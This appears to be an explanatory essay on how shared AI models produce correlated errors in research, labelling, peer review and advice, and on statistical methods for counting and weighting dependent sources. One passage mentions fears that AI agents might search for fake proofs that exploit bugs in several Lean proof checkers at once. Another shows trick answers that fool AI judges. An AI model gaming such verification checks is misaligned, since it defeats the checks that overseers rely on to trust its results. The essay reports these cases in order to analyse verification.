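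A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes one proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would make today's decisions worse to protect later ones, and it makes sense only if people's effort to learn responds to AI accuracy as strongly as the economic model requires. Another remedy, better pooling of what people learn, improves welfare in the model however strongly effort responds, because each person's effort then benefits more people and gives them more reason to learn.

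AI can help with that pooling, depending on its design. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that trains on people's beliefs and reports a combined view back to them. Some ways of weighting those beliefs improve what people learn across a broad range of circumstances, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. This is probably because a fast system soon trains on beliefs that people took from its earlier reports, and so counts the same evidence again. Separate systems that each train on one community or topic improve learning in every setting the paper considers, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

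## What shared models do to AI-assisted research

Scientists trust a result more when a second laboratory reproduces it, because two separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. A language model can now suggest a study's question, find earlier work, label the data, write the code and the text, and review the finished paper. If both teams use the same model for one of these steps, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

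### Choosing a question

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted for publication. They applied a classifier to titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and first led a project 1.37 years earlier.

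However, the AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding and measured the "diameter" of the space that a batch of papers filled. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another. AI use was concentrated on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

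The paper says AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but its comparison doesn't establish this because it compares AI papers with other papers, not fields before and after they adopted AI. AI papers make up less than 1 percent of the total, so they could cover a narrow range of topics without narrowing the field, unless they draw scientists away from other questions. Shared vocabulary could also explain some of the clustering, since two papers that mention neural networks may get similar embeddings even if they study different topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates chatbots, and their results for the years since 2023 are preliminary. The study is therefore evidence of crowding around data-rich questions, not of errors that spread from a common language model.

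The best-known warning about such crowding is Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). In an interview with Scientific American, they described two kinds of monoculture. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists turn to questions AI tools can answer, because the tools make them more productive. In a "monoculture of the knower", AI takes the place of people whose different perspectives might have helped them notice one another's false assumptions. Either could lead scientists to believe they are exploring every promising idea when they are exploring only the ones that suit their tools.

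*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and to attract more citations. The two findings are compatible, because each paper can combine unusual ideas while the papers as a group cluster around a few subjects. Hao and colleagues concede that overlapping work can help replication. The second monoculture arises only if scientists rely on models with similar perspectives, but experiments on data labelling show that models can differ a great deal.

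### Searching the literature

A model that recommends papers can direct many authors to the same part of the literature. Much of the evidence comes from nonexistent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Database searches always miss some genuine references, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

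The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that authors accept AI suggestions, some real and some invented, without checking them all. The real suggestions may do more to make research alike. In their real references, papers with invented references tended to cite more productive and more cited authors than comparable papers did. If many authors follow such suggestions, they will overlook the same lesser-known studies, including any that contradict the accepted view. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Papers with invented references also had less experienced authors, who might have favoured famous names without any help from AI.

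Studies that confirm fabricated references one by one find far fewer than Zhao and colleagues estimate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study that found at least one for every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, every 458 in 2025 and every 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out at roughly one for every seven papers. The *Lancet* study checked only references with a standard identifier, which invented references may lack. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical estimate that could include references that failed to match for other new reasons. The *Lancet* study doesn't establish that a language model produced every fabrication, since some may come from businesses that sell fake papers.

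Smaller fields show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed cases at a leading conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference in that study had a real title and the right venue but the wrong authors, so Zhao and colleagues, who checked only titles, would have counted it as genuine.

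Publication removes few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. A real reference can also mislead if the paper has been retracted. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about material from 21 retracted papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. That model is now old, but the test shows how one retracted finding could enter many literature reviews.

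### Labelling data

Researchers often have to turn text into numbers, for example by scoring essays or marking which medical records mention a side effect. People used to do most of this work, and models now do much of it. An annotator's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how much damage its mistakes will do. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulated drug trial in which three annotators read 10,000 patient records for signs of a bad reaction. The new drug's true effect on reactions is 1.0 on the scale used in the analysis.

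| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator comes closest to the truth because its mistakes do not depend on which drug a patient took. The second annotator makes the new drug look safer than it is, and reading more records would not correct this bias.

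Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the human annotators. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. When humans scored the pupils' social studies essays, the programme's effect was 0.44. Scoring by each of the eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Averaging them would not have recovered the human figure, because all eight were below it.

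The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. The original result, from crowdsourced workers, was that it does. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, gave the same result, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B differed on about half of the news fragments.

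Yang and Wang present such disagreement as evidence that models with similar scores make different mistakes. They report that models scoring above 60 percent on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16 to 38 percent of its questions. This is consistent with the evidence that models' errors are correlated. Two models that were each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors spread evenly across the wrong options, would disagree on about half of ten-option questions. The observed models differed enough to change a study's conclusion, but probably less than independent ones would have. The annotators were all models that anyone can download, and stronger models might agree more closely.

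Contradictory results can at least alert research teams to a problem when they use different models. But if they all use Gemma, every study of Russian television may find that officials get the blame, and the agreement will look like successful replication.

Suppose twenty teams test a literacy programme in different schools and score the essays with the same model. Their estimates average 0.08, and each has a standard error of 0.10, including scoring error. Because the teams share a model, their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the twenty studies provide as much information as about three independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3).

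| Pooled analysis | Assumes independent errors | Allows for the shared annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent studies | 20 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| 95% interval for the effect | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.19 |

The first analysis indicates a clear benefit, while the second cannot rule out that the programme does nothing. If the programme does nothing, the first method will still produce a statistically significant result about 45 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. The twenty estimates would also agree more closely than independent ones, which makes the result look more reliable.

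Splitting the twenty teams equally between two models with unrelated errors would raise the total to 5.4 independent studies, more than any number of teams could reach using the same model. This figure doesn't account for any bias both models share, such as the low estimates in the real literacy trial.

Yang and Wang recommend rerunning the main analysis with several models and having people label part of the data to correct the rest. For example, a team could have people score a random sample of essays from both groups of pupils. If the model understates the difference between the groups by 0.1 in that sample, the team can add 0.1 to its estimate for the full set. If each team recruits its own scorers, the correction also removes much of the error the teams share.

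### Analysis, writing and review

A model that writes analysis code makes choices, such as which cases to drop and which variables to control for. Two teams that ask the same model for code may get the same questionable choice, in which case the second analysis does little to test the first.

The choice of model can also affect what a study detects. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, a model judged whether the premises of research questions had held up. When GPT-4-turbo replaced that model, it labeled 87 of 90 premises "still plausible" and none refuted. Two of the study's conclusions disappeared because the nearly uniform labels showed little difference between the systems being compared. If a whole field had relied on GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it would have found none of these premises refuted.

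*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a paper on peer review, shows how many research steps AI can now take over. GPT-6 Luna listed the criticisms in each review and decided which ones matched, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the code and text. Three other models repeated Luna's measurements on a sample. All four found that reviewers had begun to repeat each other more, though their estimates of the increase ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Gusev notes that the models could share errors that this comparison would miss. Human labels confirmed that Luna found nearly all the criticisms, but nobody checked the matching by hand.

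The paper examines whether several reviewers still find different problems in a manuscript. It measures the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the review that lists fewer. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent in the reviews for 2026 to 21.3 percent for 2027.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
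| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems found by three reviewers | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems from the third reviewer | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Problems shared by a pair of reviewers | 0.61 | 1.10 |

A third reviewer therefore still adds a great deal, though about 11 percent less than a year earlier. Two reviewers may make the same complaint because both noticed a serious flaw. But authors and editors tend to give a repeated complaint more weight, and they shouldn't if both reviewers got it from the same model.

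AI use explains some of the overlap. A detector of AI writing flagged about 45 percent of the 2026 reviews. In the 2026 and 2027 reviews, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. At five journals and journal groups, the gap was 5.4 percentage points. To test whether similar wording could make criticisms easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews without changing their criticisms, which raised overlap by less than one percentage point. The detector also flags many reviews that a person wrote and a model only polished, so a flag does not show whether the criticisms came from the reviewer or the model. Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, perhaps because some reviewers took ideas from a model and wrote them up in their own words.

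*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), an earlier comparison of 75,800 ICLR reviews, found that fully AI-written reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small and reflects both style and substance. Gusev also cites a study in which AI reviewers took more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. If reviewers all do this, they may miss the same weakness in the main argument.

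Individual AI reviews can still be good. The AAAI conference gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on several criteria, including technical accuracy, based on 5,834 responses. In a randomized trial at another conference, ICML, allowing limited AI use made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer but hardly changed scores or decisions, according to Gusev. But a survey about single reviews cannot show whether a second AI review would find anything new, and average scores could stay the same even if reviewers missed the same flaws.

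### Proofs that need no second opinion

Mathematicians can require AI-generated proofs to be written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so accepting a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many models find it convincing.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts that had no such code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected a complete proof that contained the error.

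Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main claim is correct. Xena points out that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A formal statement can also differ from the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean can spot this error in two lines, but the statement of one recent theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

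The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a full check involves. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

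Checkers can have bugs, so using several again raises the question of whether their errors are independent. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw in the kernel that let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have that flaw. But nanoda had recently had an unrelated bug, and the flaw's discoverer showed that a single fake proof could exploit both. Checkers with independent bugs protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger two bugs at once, but less well against someone who searches for a proof that does. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared AI agents might do this, though Breitner had not seen one try without instructions. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false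 theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Few sciences have a check this fast and complete. Theoretical computer science and parts of cryptography can use the same proof checkers. Programmers can test a program by running it, though tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Chemists can make a predicted compound, biologists can determine a predicted protein's structure in the laboratory, and weather forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather a few days later. These checks don't depend on any model's output, but many cost far more than generating another prediction, so laboratories cannot test every prediction AI generates.

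In medicine, a randomized trial can test a treatment, but a shared model can still distort the result if it reads the patients' records and decides who had a side effect. Studies of meaning are even harder to check, because no instrument can measure whether, for example, a Russian news report credits officials for a good harvest. Researchers can only compare the models' labels with people's, and people who read the same report may misread it in the same way.

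## How to count independent sources and combine them

A proof checker can't settle most questions, so people have to work out how much evidence their sources provide together. It helps to trace each source to its origin, then measure how correlated the remaining sources' errors are, and only then decide how to weight them and whether to get another source.

### Tracing sources to their origin

Suppose a bakery chain wants to forecast next month's wheat price and has six forecasts, from a bank, three news articles and two chatbots. All three articles quote the bank, and one chatbot cites one of the articles, so those five forecasts count as one source. The other chatbot used no page that relied on the bank, so it counts as a second source.

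Links and dates reveal many such connections. Where they are missing, a shared oddity, such as the same misspelt name or wrong digit, is better evidence of copying than agreement on a right answer, because good sources can reach that answer separately. For an AI answer, the important facts are which model produced it and which documents the model retrieved. For a study, the important facts include who collected the data and which model labelled them. A source that copied a claim but also checked it deserves extra weight only for the check.

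Merging copies should come before any calculation, because an average correlation doesn't show which sources are redundant.

### Measuring shared errors

Tracing can miss shared sources, since the bank and the second chatbot may both depend on the same harvest figures without citing them. The bakery can also look up what each predicted over the past 60 months and subtract the actual price from each prediction to get its error. A source's average error is its bias, which the bakery can subtract from future forecasts. Once the bias is removed from the past errors, the bakery can calculate the variance of each source's errors and the correlation between them.

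If two sources' errors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the sources are worth 2 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 1.1, independent ones. If that correlation was estimated from only 60 months of data, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.69 to 0.88. The past questions also need to resemble the new one, since two forecasters whose errors differ in calm markets may make similar errors in a drought.

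For right-or-wrong answers, a measure of correlated errors should account for question difficulty. Kohli grouped sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, then randomly shuffled each model's errors within each group. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and the remaining 0.06 is the part that difficulty explains.

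### Choosing a third source

The average of the bakery's two forecasts has an error variance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90. The bakery can add one more source, either a second bank or a grain merchant who visits local farms. The second bank is as accurate as the first two sources, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs. The merchant is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.5, but the merchant's errors are uncorrelated with those of the first two sources.

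| Third source | Error variance of the best combination |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Second bank | 0.87 |
| Unlimited further banks of the same kind | 0.80 |
| Merchant, errors independent of the others | 0.56 |
| Merchant, errors correlated 0.3 with the others | 0.73 |

The merchant is the better choice as long as the correlation between the merchant's errors and those of the other two stays below about 0.59. If the merchant's errors are independent, the merchant's forecasts could help as much as the second bank's even with an error variance of 23, provided the bakery gave them a suitably small weight.

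The best weights come from the covariance matrix *C*, a table with each source's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If the weights *w* add up to 1 and the sources are unbiased, the combination's error variance is *w*ᵀ*Cw*. The weights that minimise it are

*w* = *C*⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. In practice, this means inverting the matrix, adding up each row of the inverse, and dividing each row's sum by the total of all the rows. For the first bank, the chatbot and the independent merchant, the row sums are 0.556, 0.556 and 0.667. The merchant therefore gets 37.5 percent of the weight and the other two get 31.25 percent each. The lowest possible variance is one divided by the total, or 1/1.778 = 0.56.

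With these weights, every source's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one source's covariance were lower, moving some weight to it would improve the result.

Choosing the merchant matters far more here than calculating the weights. A plain average of the three forecasts has an error variance of 0.57, almost as low as the optimum.

### When weights do harm

Precise weights can make the combined estimate worse if the correlations are uncertain. Suppose one source has a variance of 1, another has 1.5, and their measured correlation is 0.9. The formula gives the weaker source a weight of −0.35. This makes sense if the measurement is right, because the weaker source mostly shows how large the shared error is, and subtracting part of it removes some of that error. The combined estimate should then have a variance of 0.96, slightly better than the 1 from using the better source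 alone. But if the true correlation is 0.7, the same weights give a variance of 1.19.

The risk grows with the number of sources, since twenty sources have 190 pairwise correlations to estimate. When data are scarce, it is safer to forbid negative weights, pull the estimated correlations towards their average, or merge copies and then weight the sources equally. Kohli got mixed results from weighting votes by their correlations, which is a reason for such caution.

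Yes-or-no votes call for a different calculation, because the group must also decide how many votes are enough. Li and Hai used half of their questions to estimate how often each model approved good and bad items, and how the models' votes were correlated in each case. They then chose the number of approvals with the lowest expected penalty for mistakes, and tested it on the other half. On their scale, a simple majority had an average penalty of 60.3. Most of the improvement came from taking into account how serious each kind of mistake was, which lowered the penalty to 52.5 even when errors were assumed to be independent. Allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.8.

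### When to pay for an outside check

People who assume that sources are independent will undervalue checking their answers. Unanimous answers from Kohli's nine models were right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent models. Suppose a firm would lose $10,000 by acting on a wrong answer. If it treats the models as independent, it expects to lose about $1 and will conclude that it should pay no more than that for a check. The actual expected loss is about $900, so a test that reliably catches errors is worth buying at any price below that.

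A similar tenth model would cost less than the test but would probably repeat the other nine's mistakes. When there are too many unanimous answers to test individually, testing a random sample is a compromise that also shows how often the whole panel is wrong.

### Estimating dependence without known answers

Some methods try to infer shared errors from the answers alone. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI judges that score text. It treats each score as a mixture of the text's true quality, the judge's own noise, and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers.

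The method splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts, one for direct links between particular judges and one for a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It must then identify which factor represents quality. By default it uses the strongest, on the assumption that judges agree mainly because they recognise good work. It gives more weight to judges whose scores follow this factor closely.

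Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six sets of numerical ratings, CARE had a lower error than every rival method. The largest reduction they report is 26.8 percent relative to a majority vote, but on the same data CARE's error was only about 8 percent lower than the best rival's. The more elaborate version was more accurate than every rival method on five of six sets of yes-or-no judgments and comparisons. The simpler version did worse than a majority vote on three of those six, so a user without known answers to check against could pick the wrong version.

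CARE also rejected some trick answers more often than a majority vote of the judges did. When the answer was only the words "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it 67 percent of the time and CARE never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", the majority vote accepted it 56 percent of the time and CARE accepted it 37 percent of the time.

The simpler version's guarantees assume that the hidden factors are independent of one another and affect the judges in clearly different patterns. If every judge shares an error to the same degree, the method cannot separate it from quality. Suppose each score is the sum of quality, a shared error and the judge's own noise, each with a variance of 1. Any two judges' scores then have a covariance of 2. The same scores would fit equally well if quality had a variance of 2 and there were no shared error, because the covariance would still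 be 2. Yet the average of a very large panel would have a correlation with quality of 1 without the shared error and only 0.71 with it.

If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the default rule of treating the strongest factor as quality will pick out length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for cases where the strongest factor may be the wrong one. One is to choose the factor that affects the judges most evenly, which would not help against an error they all share evenly. The other is to compare the factors with a small set of human ratings, which could help as long as the people do not share the error. The surprisingly popular rule also works without an answer key, but it needs an informed minority.

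### When agreement is too good to be true

Unanimous results can mean that the whole procedure is faulty. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot found in Britain. Before testing, the pot is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is right 70 percent of the time, but 1 percent of pots were made in a way that causes a positive result 90 percent of the time, wherever the clay came from. After five positive tests in a row, the pot is 95 percent likely to be British. After twenty, that probability falls to 62 percent, because so many positives suggest that the pot is among the 1 percent on which the test does not work.

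The same can happen in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues cite an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52 percent of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13 percent of the time. They then suppose that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses in those pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect, assuming it was 50 percent before any witness chose.

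| Witnesses, all in agreement | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

Some dissent can therefore be reassuring. If 1 in 100 line-ups is biased and seven of ten witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 99.5 percent, far higher than if all ten do, because three dissenters are much more likely in a fair line-up than in a biased one. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty. The Talmud instead explains the rule by the court's duty to wait a day before sentencing, in case new points emerged for the defence.

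The paradox arises only if the failure makes agreement more likely than honest success does and leaves the answers uninformative. Kohli's panel was right more often when unanimous than when divided, so it did not behave this way overall. Li and Hai find that unanimous approval can become weaker evidence if models' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. In their data, the average correlations for models from different families were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.58, though individual pairs differed more.

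### How much dissent to expect

Even excellent independent advisers should often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often at least two advisers will be on each side of a yes-or-no question. For *K* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p*, and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the answer is

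1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*)

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each 90 percent accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but at least two advisers dissent about 61 percent of the time. A user who sees a split may lose confidence in an answer that is almost certainly correct.

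The size of the majority still matters. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. When they split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5 percent of the time.

More agreement than independent sources would produce is evidence of dependence. Nine independent judges who were each right 68 percent of the time would all agree on about 3 percent of questions, but Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 32 percent.

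Sasahara and colleagues turn this into a test. A user estimates the advisers' accuracy from questions with known answers, calculates how often independent advisers with that accuracy should split, and compares the result with how often the actual advisers split. Fourteen independent advisers with 70 percent accuracy should split 95 percent of the time. In simulations where a common factor linked the advisers' answers, they split 82.5 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 63 percent at 0.5.

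Differences in question difficulty can make independent advisers look dependent. If the advisers are 89 percent accurate on half the questions and 51 percent accurate on the rest, they split only 73 percent of the time, even though they err independently on each question. The test therefore has to allow for differences in difficulty and in the advisers' accuracy.

A normal amount of dissent does not establish independence either. Suppose four advisers are all correct 50 percent of the time, split two against two 40 percent of the time, and are all wrong 10 percent of the time. Each adviser is then correct 70 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two advisers' answers averages 0.37. Yet they split two against two more often than independent advisers of the same accuracy, who would do so 26 percent of the time.

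If the question, model and settings stay the same, repeated samples from one model are independent draws from its answers, so the formula applies exactly. But the formula gives the same rate of splits whether the model is right 90 percent of the time on a question or wrong 90 percent of the time, so the samples show how consistent the model is but not whether it is correct.

### Why people count evidence twice

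People often treat repeated information as new even when they know how it reached them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their experiment, four computers each produced an unbiased estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries. In one version, each intermediary passed on one other computer's estimate. In the other, each intermediary reported the average of that computer's estimate and A's.

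Suppose A's estimate is 40 and the other three computers' estimates are each 80. The best estimate is their average, 70. Each intermediary averages A's estimate with one of the 80s and reports 60. Averaging the four visible numbers, 40 and three 60s, gives 55 because A's estimate is included in all four. A participant can correct this by doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting A's estimate, which recovers the 80s.

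Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 for fully correcting for the overlap to 1 for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without them. Neither tripling the payment for accuracy nor ten rounds of practice made a difference. Some people corrected for the overlap almost perfectly, but most ignored much or all of it.

Markets did not remove the error. When groups of four buyers and four sellers traded assets whose value was the unknown number, prices were often too high or too low in the direction expected from double counting, even though the traders learned the true value after every round.

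Groups also struggle when correlated evidence may be misleading. In experiments that Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas published in 2026, the correlation between signals depended on the true state of the world. Both individuals and small groups often treated the correlated signals as independent, according to Sasahara and colleagues' summary. People make a related mistake when investing. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave people pairs of investment problems that offered the same possible returns through differently correlated assets. People should have chosen equivalent portfolios in both problems, but they chose very different ones.

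### What helps people correct for overlap

People fail to correct for overlap mostly because they don't notice it, not because the arithmetic is hard. When the intermediaries in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment simply multiplied their estimates by 1.5, almost everyone corrected for it. The median score for neglecting overlap between reports also fell to zero in a simpler version of the task.

Hints also worked well. Telling participants to think carefully about what the intermediaries did lowered the median score to 0.09, and advising them to work out the computers' original estimates lowered it to zero. The average score was still about 0.25 after the first hint, down from 0.62, because some people kept counting A's estimate more than once. An assistant could give users a similar hint by grouping its references by original source, though these experiments did not test that.

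Seeing examples of how outcomes vary together can also help people account for correlation. *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, by Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, found that investors ignored correlation when they read a description of the probabilities, but took it into account when they sampled the assets' joint returns themselves. The nearest equivalent for a panel of AI models would be for users to look through past questions with every model's answer marked right or wrong, and see how often the models failed together.
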